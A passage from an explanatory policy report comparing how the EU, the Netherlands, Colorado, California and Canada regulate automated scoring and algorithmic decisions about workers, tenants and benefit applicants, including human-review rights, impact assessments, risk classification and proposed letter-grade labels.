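| 2023 | Fine over information and access | €10 million | Dutch state |
| 2024 | Fine over data transfers | €290 million | Dutch state |
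| 2026 | Fine over automated deactivations | €824.99 million | Dutch state, if it survives appeal |

None of the three fines compensates drivers. The reinstatement order was the most direct remedy because it gave drivers their work back (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). It is a weak precedent, though, because Uber had not appeared in court and the judges ruled without hearing its side.

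The €584,000 went to drivers because Uber had failed to give them the explanations that the Court of Appeal had ordered. The penalty was growing by €4,000 a day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). This is better than a fine in one respect, since the company pays for each day of delay and the money goes to the people waiting. But only two drivers received it, and it paid them for Uber's failure to explain its decisions rather than for lost earnings.

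Compensation for the others would have to come from further lawsuits. PersonalData.IO says it is preparing a class action. The foundation WIE International has brought a collective claim that goes beyond deactivation. According to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, an entry in the Dutch courts' register, the foundation argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when software alone sets a driver's pay for a trip and decides who is offered it. If that claim succeeds, Article 22 will apply to decisions Uber makes for every trip, and checking each one by hand beforehand would be impossible.

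### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since written more specific rules for platforms. The European Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021 to help platform workers obtain employee status and to make automated management more transparent and fair, according to the Council of the EU's *Voorstel voor een richtlijn van het Europees Parlement en de Raad*. The EU adopted the directive in October 2024. Its rules on automated management protect self-employed drivers as well as employees.

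- **Before a decision.** The platform must tell workers which automated systems it uses, what the main factors are and how much they count, and on what grounds it may suspend or remove someone.
- **The decision itself.** A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, a rule that resembles California's ban on dismissal by software alone.
- **Afterwards.** The worker must get written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated her rights, it must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

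These rules would have settled much of the argument over Uber. They explicitly cover suspensions, so a platform can't defend an automated block by saying it was brief. The right to an explanation covers decisions that software only supported, which removes the uncertainty Metikoš describes. Platforms must also give reviewers the training and authority to overrule the software, and may not punish them for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their systems' decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the same 4% ceiling.

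Human review can still be symbolic under the directive, because a tired employee who approves every suspension counts as a human reviewer. Regulators would have to show that the employee lacked the time or authority to reject a suspension, much as the drivers did in the Amsterdam case.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it is still unclear how many met the deadline. Because a directive binds governments, a driver in a country without such a law generally cannot enforce it against a private company and has to rely on Article 22.

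## Notice and appeal rules in Colorado and California

Colorado and California have each written rules that cover several kinds of consequential decisions, including hiring, housing and lending. Both sets of rules apply from 1 January 2027. Colorado's replaced a much more demanding law before any company had to obey it.

### How Colorado's first law shrank

In 2024 the Colorado General Assembly passed SB 24-205, which aimed to stop automated systems from treating people worse because of traits such as race or age. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments (structured studies of a system's likely effects). The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but legislators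 postponed it to 30 June, the date given in Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

When Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law, he objected in his signing letter that it regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent, and he asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) reports that technology companies warned the law's burdens would lead them to avoid doing business in Colorado, a prediction that can't be checked because the law never applied.

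Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that companies no longer have to report discrimination risks to the attorney general. The new law keeps the provisions on notices, data correction and human review.

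The dropped duties were the ones that could have made a company check thousands of people's scores for faults, as researchers did with the health-cost score.

SB 26-189 confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination statutes, a point Derek Mobley had to argue in court against Workday. Courts will divide fault between the two, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. Polis had proposed a similar limit in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

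### What a refused applicant can do in Colorado

Suppose Daniel applies to rent a flat in Denver. The landlord's software predicts how likely each applicant is to miss rent payments, and the landlord turns him down. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives him rights at four points.

1. Before using the software, the landlord must tell applicants about it. A prominent notice or link near the application form is enough, and Daniel cannot opt out.
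2. Within 30 days of the refusal, the landlord must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. Daniel can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of data it used. The landlord may withhold trade secrets but must tell him that it has done so.
3. Daniel can ask how to see his data and correct anything false.
4. He can ask for meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and not default to the software's output.

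The landlord has to explain the software's role but, unlike a lender refusing a loan, does not have to give specific reasons for the refusal. Draft rules that the attorney general's office published in August would require somewhat more. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a deployer would violate them if it could not explain how the software influenced the decision and used the person's data.

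The right to correct data does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If Daniel's file contains an eviction that belongs to another man with the same name, he can have it corrected. But if every fact in the file is true and the software rates him a poor risk because he has moved three times in four years, he has nothing to correct, even if frequent movers pay their rent as reliably as anyone else. A human reviewer can disregard his score, but the software will keep giving other frequent movers the same low score.

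The reason for this exclusion is that a prediction, such as a 30% chance that Daniel will miss a payment, does not become false when he pays on time. The model may still be wrong about people like him, but finding that out would require checking the records of many tenants, and the law does not require anyone to do so.

The attorney general's office issued a revised draft of the rules on 6 October. The draft treats a final score or rank as personal data that a deployer must hand over on request, so Daniel might at least get to see his score. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, and warns that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. But one score reveals little, and American lenders already have to disclose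 the credit score behind a refusal.

The draft would also make deployers name their data sources, such as a particular data broker or court, while the Chamber wants them to give only categories. Daniel needs the name, because a category like "public records" would not tell him whom to ask about the other man's eviction. The Chamber has a better case against the draft's presumption that a deployer knows where its vendor's suppliers got their data, since a small landlord often won't know.

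The law has large exemptions. It leaves out most decisions by health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law, so patients could not use it to challenge the health-cost score. Its employment rules apply only where there is an actual or possible employer-employee relationship, so they probably exclude drivers who work as independent contractors. Insurers covered by a separate Colorado statute on their algorithms count as compliant. Creditors can use their federal refusal notice if it also contains the information Colorado requires.

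### When a score "materially influences" a decision

Daniel has these rights only if the software "materially influenced" the refusal. Its output must have been more than a trivial factor in the decision and must have affected the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Clerical uses do not count.

The law also exempts tools that a person uses solely to summarise, translate or organise information. This exemption may become important as landlords and employers start using language models. Any summary of a rental application leaves things out, and one that opens with a missed payment could sway a landlord as much as a low score. A system that also produces a recommendation or prediction can lose the exemption, but it is unclear whether a system that only produces a slanted summary would.

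Influence is hard to prove because it happens in the decision-maker's mind. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible tests, and the October draft keeps one. That test presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output was about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. Fisher Phillips applied the August version to a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. A deployer can rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information.

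The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* objects that agreement between a score and a decision does not show that one caused the other. The logic is sound. Suppose the software recommends refusing 20% of applicants, and a landlord who pays no attention to it also refuses 20%, with no connection between the two. They would still agree in most cases:

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

But the presumption only determines who must produce evidence, and the deployer has that evidence. A large landlord could run a test that an applicant could not, by hiding the score on a random tenth of applications. If low-scoring applicants were approved equally often whether or not anyone saw their scores, the landlord would have good evidence that the software was not affecting decisions.

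Consumer advocates think the draft is too weak. At the October hearing, a lawyer for EPIC, a privacy group, testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". EPIC also filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. Earlier comments by EPIC, CFA and Fairplay (2026) cite CFA's call for federal regulators to clarify that lenders must look for less discriminatory algorithms. Such a duty would restore part of what Colorado dropped, but creating it would probably require a new law.

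### A clerk who glances at the score

California's regulations, issued under the state's privacy act, use a much narrower definition. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover software only if it "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations also leave out most small companies, whereas Colorado has no size threshold. A business must comply with California's rules only if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing data.

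Take a lender whose software scores applicants from 0 to 100 and recommends refusing anyone below 40. A clerk makes the final decision. (California's privacy act exempts much of the data that lenders handle under federal financial privacy law, which this example ignores.)

| What the clerk does | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Glances at each score and follows it | Covered | Covered |
| Understands the score, reads the whole file and can overrule the software, but gives the score weight | Covered if the score affects the outcome | Not covered |
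| Decides first and opens the score afterwards | Not covered, if the lender can prove it | Not covered |

Neither state's definition lets a company escape the law by adding a nominal human reviewer, since a clerk who only glances at the score has not analysed anything. In practice, this kind of evasion, a common objection to such laws, is easier in California, where the lender first judges whether its clerk is doing enough. If it decides that she is, it sends no notice, and applicants may never learn that a score existed. New York's hiring law has the same weakness. In Colorado, the lender gains little by adding a clerk, because the law still covers the score if it affects the outcome.

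The two states differ most on the case of the conscientious clerk in the second row. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wants Colorado to move closer to California by presuming that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a person keeps full authority over the decision. But a score can still have a large effect when a person has that authority. Doctors had it when they used the health-cost score, and they corrected little of the score's bias.

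People covered by California's regulations get more than Daniel would. The business must tell them beforehand how the software works and what the alternative process is. It must let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. They can also ask for the output and the parameters that produced it. One exemption from the opt-out and appeal duty covers tools used in hiring or admissions solely to assess applicants' ability to perform, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exemption therefore needs evidence that its tool works, which New York's bias audits do not provide.

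The review on appeal could also be a formality. Seyfarth, a law firm, reports that Colorado's August draft called for an independent reviewer who can change the outcome and does not use the software for help. Crenshaw argues that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision, but the statutory definition also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not default to the software's output. The phrase "commercially reasonable" leaves a bigger gap, because a deployer can argue that a proper review would cost too much and offer none.

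### Dismissal by software alone

California has a separate law for current workers, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. He had vetoed a forerunner, SB 7, in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings and 90-Day Notice* (2026) reports that he had called SB 7's notice rules too burdensome, and that the new bill required notice only after an employer had used the software.

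SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Employers that rely primarily on such a system must provide human review, notice and access to data, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). A press account on Sen. Jerry McNerney's website, *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), reports that the reviewer must look at the decision and corroborate it.

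Suppose software in a warehouse counts a packer's idle minutes and recommends dismissing her. A manager who signs the form after reading the same count has not corroborated anything. He would need other evidence, such as whether the conveyor belt had broken down that week. This is close to what the Amsterdam appeal court wanted from Uber's reviewers. An employer could still claim that the software was one factor among several and that the decision did not rely "primarily" on it. McNerney argued for the bill on the grounds that employers are using more AI to cut costs and that human oversight would prevent abuses, according to his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026).

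Workers may also be better able to enforce California's bill than Daniel is to enforce Colorado's law. According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2026), the bill as it stood in May provided for enforcement by the state's Labor Commissioner or public prosecutors, as well as penalties and civil lawsuits.

### One enforcer, held back by a court order

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce SB 26-189. If Daniel's landlord ignores his request for a review, Daniel can complain but cannot sue under the act. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, he must give the company 60 days to fix it, called a cure period, before taking action, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. His office must also report each January how many actions it has filed and how many cure periods it has offered. The first report is due in 2028, and both the cure period and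 the reporting duty expire at the start of 2030, so there will be only two reports.

The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work in 2026–27, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time employee. That would not pay for many investigations, and New York's experience shows that a regulator can miss a lot if it waits for complaints.

A lawsuit further delays enforcement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* records that xAI, the developer of the Grok language model, challenged the 2024 law in federal court in April 2026. The company argued that the law violated free speech by forcing developers to promote the state's views on matters such as racial justice, and objected that its definition of discrimination exempted efforts to increase diversity. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side and argued that companies would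 adjust their systems by race to avoid liability.

The attorney general, xAI and the federal government agreed to pause enforcement while the case continues. The *Minute Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado bars the attorney general from starting any enforcement, including an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order explicitly covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, which includes SB 26-189, and its wording does not limit it to xAI.

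xAI has 28 days after the state adopts final rules to file its request, and it had not filed by mid-November. If the state adopted the rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January. If the court ruled on 12 March, the attorney general could act only on violations that occurred after 26 March. Read literally, the order bars enforcement based on when a violation happened, so it would permanently protect a landlord who ignored Daniel in February, and nobody could enforce Daniel's rights.

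The replacement law may have weakened xAI's case, since it drops the duty of care that both complaints attacked. The order lets xAI amend its complaint, and the most likely new target is probably the information that companies must disclose.

### Do the rules cost more than they protect?

Business groups say that Colorado's rules are too costly and arrive too late. At the October hearing, they complained about conflicts with existing laws and a tight timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw asks for at least twelve months to comply after the rules are final, and points out that the attorney general's office has published no estimate of compliance costs. The office has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw says this promise does not bind it later.

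The complaint about timing is fair, because companies were still commenting on a draft nine weeks before the start date. The court order gives them some of the delay they want, but they can't know how long it will last. The lack of a cost estimate is also a problem, although the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026) notes that anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposed rules' publication.

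To estimate roughly where the burden would fall, suppose legal advice and record-keeping cost any company $30,000 a year, each notice costs $1, and each human review costs $60. Suppose also that one in twenty refused applicants asks for a review, and one in five reviews changes the decision. All of these figures are guesses.

| | Large landlord | Small landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals a year | 2,000 | 40 |
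| Reviews | 100 | 2 |
| Total cost | $38,000 | $30,160 |
| Decisions changed | 20 | 0.4 |
| Cost per changed decision | $1,900 | $75,400 |

A price of $1,900 seems reasonable for the large landlord to reverse a wrongful refusal of a home, and would be reasonable for a job too. The small landlord's cost is hard to defend. Almost all of it is fixed, so standard notices and documents from the software's developer would help far more than weakening applicants' rights. SB 26-189 already requires developers to give deployers instructions for human review and a description of the system's intended uses, known limitations and training data.

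CCIA argues that the low threshold for material influence and other ambiguities could discourage the use of AI in Colorado. This objection is weaker against SB 26-189 than against the old law, because a company can use any score if it tells people and answers their requests, without having to show that the score is accurate or fair. Dropping the duty of care and the impact assessments made the law cheaper to comply with, but also removed the parts most likely to uncover a bad model. A size threshold like California's would spare small landlords the fixed costs, but leave their tenants with no right to an explanation or a review.

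## Risk levels for scoring systems in Canada and the European Union

Colorado dropped its requirement for impact assessments before any company had to carry one out. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's register of government AI, explains that Canada introduced impact assessments for its federal departments in 2019. A department answers a questionnaire, and its answers determine a risk level from I to IV, which sets the department's duties. The EU's AI Act also bases duties on risk, but it classifies a system by its purpose. Its main rules for scoring systems will apply from December 2027.

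### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's rules apply to any technology that assists or replaces an official in making a decision about someone's rights, privileges or interests. They cover simple rule-based software as well as machine learning, but they do not apply to private companies.

A department fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment when it starts designing a system and again before launch, then publishes the final version. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the assessment had 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (the steps a department takes to control the risk) as of May 2026. The last column below gives invented scores for software that decides applications for a disability benefit.

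| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Benefit software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **92** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | 55 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **62** |

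The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the wording of the questions. Officials say, for example, whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether it keeps learning while in use, and whether the effects of a decision will be brief or last for months, years or forever. Topics covered by the mitigation questions include bias tests, audit trails, appeals and privacy.

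Impact and data account for 63% of the risk points and the algorithm for 9%. A high level therefore mostly reflects the importance of the decision and the sensitivity of the data rather than the quality of the model.

Mitigation earns a discount, but only if the department gets at least 80% of the mitigation points:

current score = raw score, if mitigation is below 80%

current score = 0.85 × raw score, if mitigation is 80% or more

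The level depends on the current score as a percentage of 169. Level I is 25% or less, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75%, and Level IV is 76% or more.

The benefit software has a raw score of 92, or 54%, which would put it in Level III. The discount requires 61.6 mitigation points (80% of 77), and the software has 62. The discount lowers its current score to 78.2, or 46%, which puts it in Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would have stayed in Level III.

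That one point matters a great deal to applicants. These are the main duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
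| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

With 62 points, the software may refuse applications for the disability benefit by itself, whereas an official would have to decide every application if it had 61. At Level I, the department only has to publish a general explanation of common results, but at the higher levels it must explain each refusal to the person concerned.

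The discount gives departments a reason to plan safeguards early, but it can lower a Level III system to Level II only if the raw score is below about 59%. A system with the maximum raw score would still score 85% after the discount and stay in Level IV. The all-or-nothing threshold is also crude. A department can miss any 15 mitigation points and still get the full discount, so thorough record-keeping could make up for weak consultation. The directive separately requires departments to develop bias tests before launch, so leaving them out would break the rules, but it might not change the system's level.

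### Coverage, quality and self-scoring

Departments were slow to submit assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report that they had submitted only one, which came from the Treasury Board itself. It also mentions an early criticism that the impact score leaves room for interpretation.

Quality was still a concern when the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted on its third review of the directive. Stakeholders asked for better assessments, easier access to them, stronger oversight and a public register. Amendments in 2023 then required departments to publish the assessment and the peer review findings before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the staff who oversee the tool call it a work in progress.

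Canada now has a register of government AI too. The OECD describes it as an early version that the government assembled from impact assessments, access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other sources. The published assessments alone evidently didn't cover all of the government's AI. The directive covers only systems that help make decisions about people, so this doesn't prove that departments broke the rules.

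The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps manage employment insurance work lists a raw score of 30 and places the tool in Level I, so it needed no peer review or notice. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, an earlier version of the questionnaire had a maximum of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. If the department used that version, the tool scored 24% of the maximum risk points, and three more points would have put it in Level II.

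Public Services and Procurement Canada published an assessment with a raw score of 54, a mitigation score of 37 and a current score of 46. On the same 46-point mitigation scale, 37 is the lowest whole number that earns the discount, though this doesn't show that anyone adjusted the answers. The discount didn't change the level, because the raw score of 54 out of 126 (43%) was already in Level II.

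Old and new scores are not directly comparable. A raw score of 40 would have been Level II on the 126-point scale but is Level I on the 169-point scale. However, the same system might score higher on the current questionnaire because it has 14 more risk questions.

A more serious problem is that officials who don't know an answer are told to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation, since an unknown safeguard earns nothing, but it can understate risk. An official who doesn't know how long the effects of a refusal last would choose "brief", and the department would get a lower risk score than one that had found that they last for years. Giving unknown risks the highest score would encourage departments to find out.

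Peer review might catch optimistic answers, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires it only for systems at Level II or above. If optimistic answers place a system at Level I, the department therefore doesn't have to get the review that might have caught them.

### How the EU classifies a system

The AI Act regulates companies as well as public bodies. It classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the developer (the "provider" in the Act) states in the instructions and sales material. Classifying a scoring system takes four steps.

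1. Check that it is an AI system. Software that only carries out rules written by people is outside the Act, though it would be within Canada's directive.
2. Check whether the Act prohibits the practice. Article 5 lists the bans.
3. Check whether Annex III lists the purpose. If so, the system is normally high-risk.
4. Check whether an exemption applies. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions.

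Few or no duties apply to systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk, although chatbot users, for example, must be told that they are not talking to a human. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models.

The ban on social scoring covers scores that rate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Such a score is illegal if it leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. A city that used people's parking fines to rank them for nursery places would probably violate the ban. A lender that refuses a loan because of missed repayments would not, since the data and the decision both concern credit. It is harder to say whether the ban would cover SyRI, which linked records from many Dutch public bodies.

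Annex III covers most of the scoring systems that have caused trouble in Europe. Its list includes software that

- assesses people's creditworthiness, unless the purpose is to detect financial fraud
- filters job applications or evaluates candidates
- monitors workers, assigns tasks based on their behaviour or informs decisions to dismiss them
- helps public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or whether to reduce or reclaim them.

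Uber's deactivation software would fall under the third item. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably fall under the fourth, although the city might argue that the system only flagged applications for investigation.

The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, look for deviations from past decisions, or prepare material for a human assessment. Software that puts CVs into a standard format might qualify. But a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning it uses automated processing to evaluate things such as their finances, behaviour or performance at work. Nearly all automated scoring does this, so a developer that claims the exemption for a credit score or a ranking of job candidates will almost certainly be wrong.

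### What high-risk status requires

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also be appropriately accurate. Before selling it, the developer must carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements.

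Developers of credit, hiring and benefits systems do this assessment themselves. They check their own quality controls and documentation against the Act, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor.

Self-assessment is common in European product law, where it usually relies on detailed technical standards. The standards for high-risk AI are late, so until they exist, each developer has to decide how much bias testing is enough and then certify that it has done that testing.

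The 2026 amendments remove one obstacle that many US lenders still face when they test for bias. The EU now lets developers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. This requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that score people for credit or for life or health insurance. They must describe who will be affected, what harm might result, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong, and send the results to the national regulator. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, this assessment does not produce a score or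 change anyone's duties. Private employers that use hiring software generally do not have to do one.

The amendments let deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, and they require the EU's AI Office to develop a template questionnaire. This will save work, but a bank could end up with a document that covers data security at length and barely addresses whether its score is fair.

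Developers must register high-risk systems in a public EU database. Public authorities must also register that they use them, but banks and employers do not have to. A rejected loan applicant could look up a scoring product in the database but could not find out there whether her bank uses it.

Deployers, such as banks, must tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person seriously affected by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a person made the final decision, so it covers decisions by a conscientious clerk, which California's rules leave out. However, the explanation comes from the deployer, which may know little about how the developer's model works. The SCHUFA ruling closed a similar gap by letting people question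 the credit bureau.

### When the EU rules apply

The duties for high-risk scoring systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them by 16 months. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national bodies to supervise and assess AI. The dates below come from the regulation's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

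| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the prohibitions, including the ban on social scoring |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, such as credit, hiring and benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

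The right to an explanation, in Article 86, formally began to apply in August 2026. The amendments do not mention it, but they postpone the rules that make a system high-risk. Since the article covers only high-risk systems, people probably can't use it before December 2027.

If a private company puts a credit score or hiring software into use before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid big changes, even improvements. Many credit models will lose this protection in time because they need updating as borrowers and the economy change, but the Act sets a final compliance date only for public systems.

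### Classifying by answers or by purpose

Two teams assessing Smart Check could assign it different risk levels in Canada if one saw a needless fraud investigation as a brief inconvenience and the other considered families waiting months for money. In the EU, both teams would have to classify the software as high-risk because its purpose is to screen welfare applications.

The EU's method is more predictable and harder to influence with optimistic answers, but it gives every hiring tool that ranks candidates the same class, whether the tool handles ten applicants for a summer job or a million for permanent posts. Canada's method can distinguish such cases, and its four levels let departments put less effort into a minor permit than into a disability benefit.

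Neither scheme rates how well a system works. Canada's questionnaire includes a question on whether officials have compared performance across groups, but none on whether the predicted outcome is a good stand-in for what the department wants to know. The American health-cost score accurately predicted the wrong outcome, and it could have passed such a comparison. The EU requires accuracy, but a system's risk class does not depend on how accurate it is. An official choosing between two products would need a performance rating, something closer to a consumer label.

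Smart Check also shows that a developer may know little about a system's problems before launch, since its worst ones appeared only in the live pilot. Both schemes require monitoring after launch, and Canada also requires departments to publish information on how effective their systems are. Monitoring and publication are likely to reveal more about a system than a risk level or class chosen in advance.

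### How to get a lower rating

In Canada, the easiest way to get a lower risk level is to answer the questions generously. The benefit software, with a raw score of 92, would reach Level II without any mitigation discount if its designers removed eight points, since 84 out of 169 is just under 50%. They could do this without lying by calling an impact "moderate" instead of "high" on a few questions where either answer is defensible. Many of the mitigation questions at the design stage are about what the department will do, so it also gets credit for a consultation it has only planned.

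The assessment before launch is meant to correct this by requiring the department to report what it has done. Officials may also have to show documents that support their answers, and anyone can read the published result. But the Treasury Board, which oversees compliance, belongs to the same government that wants to use the software. The directive sets no fixed fine for a false answer and leaves the consequences to the Treasury Board. A department also has a reason to prefer Level II to Level III, because Level II requires neither a human decision in each case nor the approval of the department's most senior official.

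In the EU, a developer gains most by keeping its system out of the high-risk class. It might claim that its software for ranking job applicants only organises their files and prepares material for a recruiter. The developer must document its reasoning and register the system, but the 2026 amendments removed two items from the registration form, including the short summary of why the system is not high-risk, so the public will see which exemption the developer claims but not why. National regulators can still demand the full assessment, reclassify the system and fine a developer that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for smaller companies.

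The amendments cut paperwork for honest developers of minor tools, but they also remove the easiest way for journalists and researchers to spot a weak claim. A regulator with thousands of registrations will have to decide which assessments to request, and a one-paragraph summary would have helped it choose. Bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documents, but they now get them through the national AI regulator.

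General-purpose chatbots provide another way around the rules. If a chatbot's developer does not intend it for hiring, it starts outside the high-risk class. An employer that sets it up to rank applicants legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with duties that include the conformity assessment. The original developer would normally have to supply documentation and technical access, but under the amended Act it can avoid that duty by stating clearly that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A small employer could then be responsible for certifying a model it cannot inspect, and might not realise that it has become a provider.

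## Letter grades for algorithms and AI developers

An official can use Canada's risk levels and the EU's risk classes to judge how much harm a scoring system could do, but not to decide which of two products is better. Letter grades are meant to allow that comparison. Shoppers already use them to compare fridges and breakfast cereals, and several researchers have proposed similar labels for algorithms. Other groups publish grades for AI models and for the companies that develop them.

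### Labels modelled on fridges and food

An early proposal, the 2019 AI ethics label from a group at the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, would grade a system from A to G on six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. To grade something as vague as privacy, assessors would break it down into criteria, then indicators, then facts they could observe. In *AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell (2024) considers the label by far the most developed method of its kind, but finds that it was never widely adopted. She suspects that companies had too little reason to use it and that it was too far from what the law requires.

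Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution modelled her proposal on Energy Star, the US government's mark for efficient appliances. At the Brookings webinar *How Incentive-Based Rating Systems Can Mitigate Online Biases* (2022), she explained that companies, government agencies and consumer groups would agree on standards for fair algorithms, and systems that met them could carry a recognisable mark. The people affected by a system would also rate how it had treated them, since software that works in the lab may disadvantage some groups in use.

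Galdon Clavell's proposed "algo-score" would give a system a letter grade based on three areas. She wrote the proposal for an expert programme of the European Data Protection Board, which does not necessarily share her views.

- **Governance.** Has the developer appointed people responsible for data protection and AI, followed the relevant technical standards, carried out impact assessments and recorded where its data came from?
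- **Fairness and performance.** Has it documented the dataset and the model, reported key metrics and run experimental tests?
- **Monitoring after launch.** Does it commission regular bias audits, report incidents and offer people a way to seek redress?

A developer earns a higher letter grade by completing more of these tasks. It can also add up to three plus signs to any letter, for example by having an independent auditor verify its information or by giving researchers access to its data.

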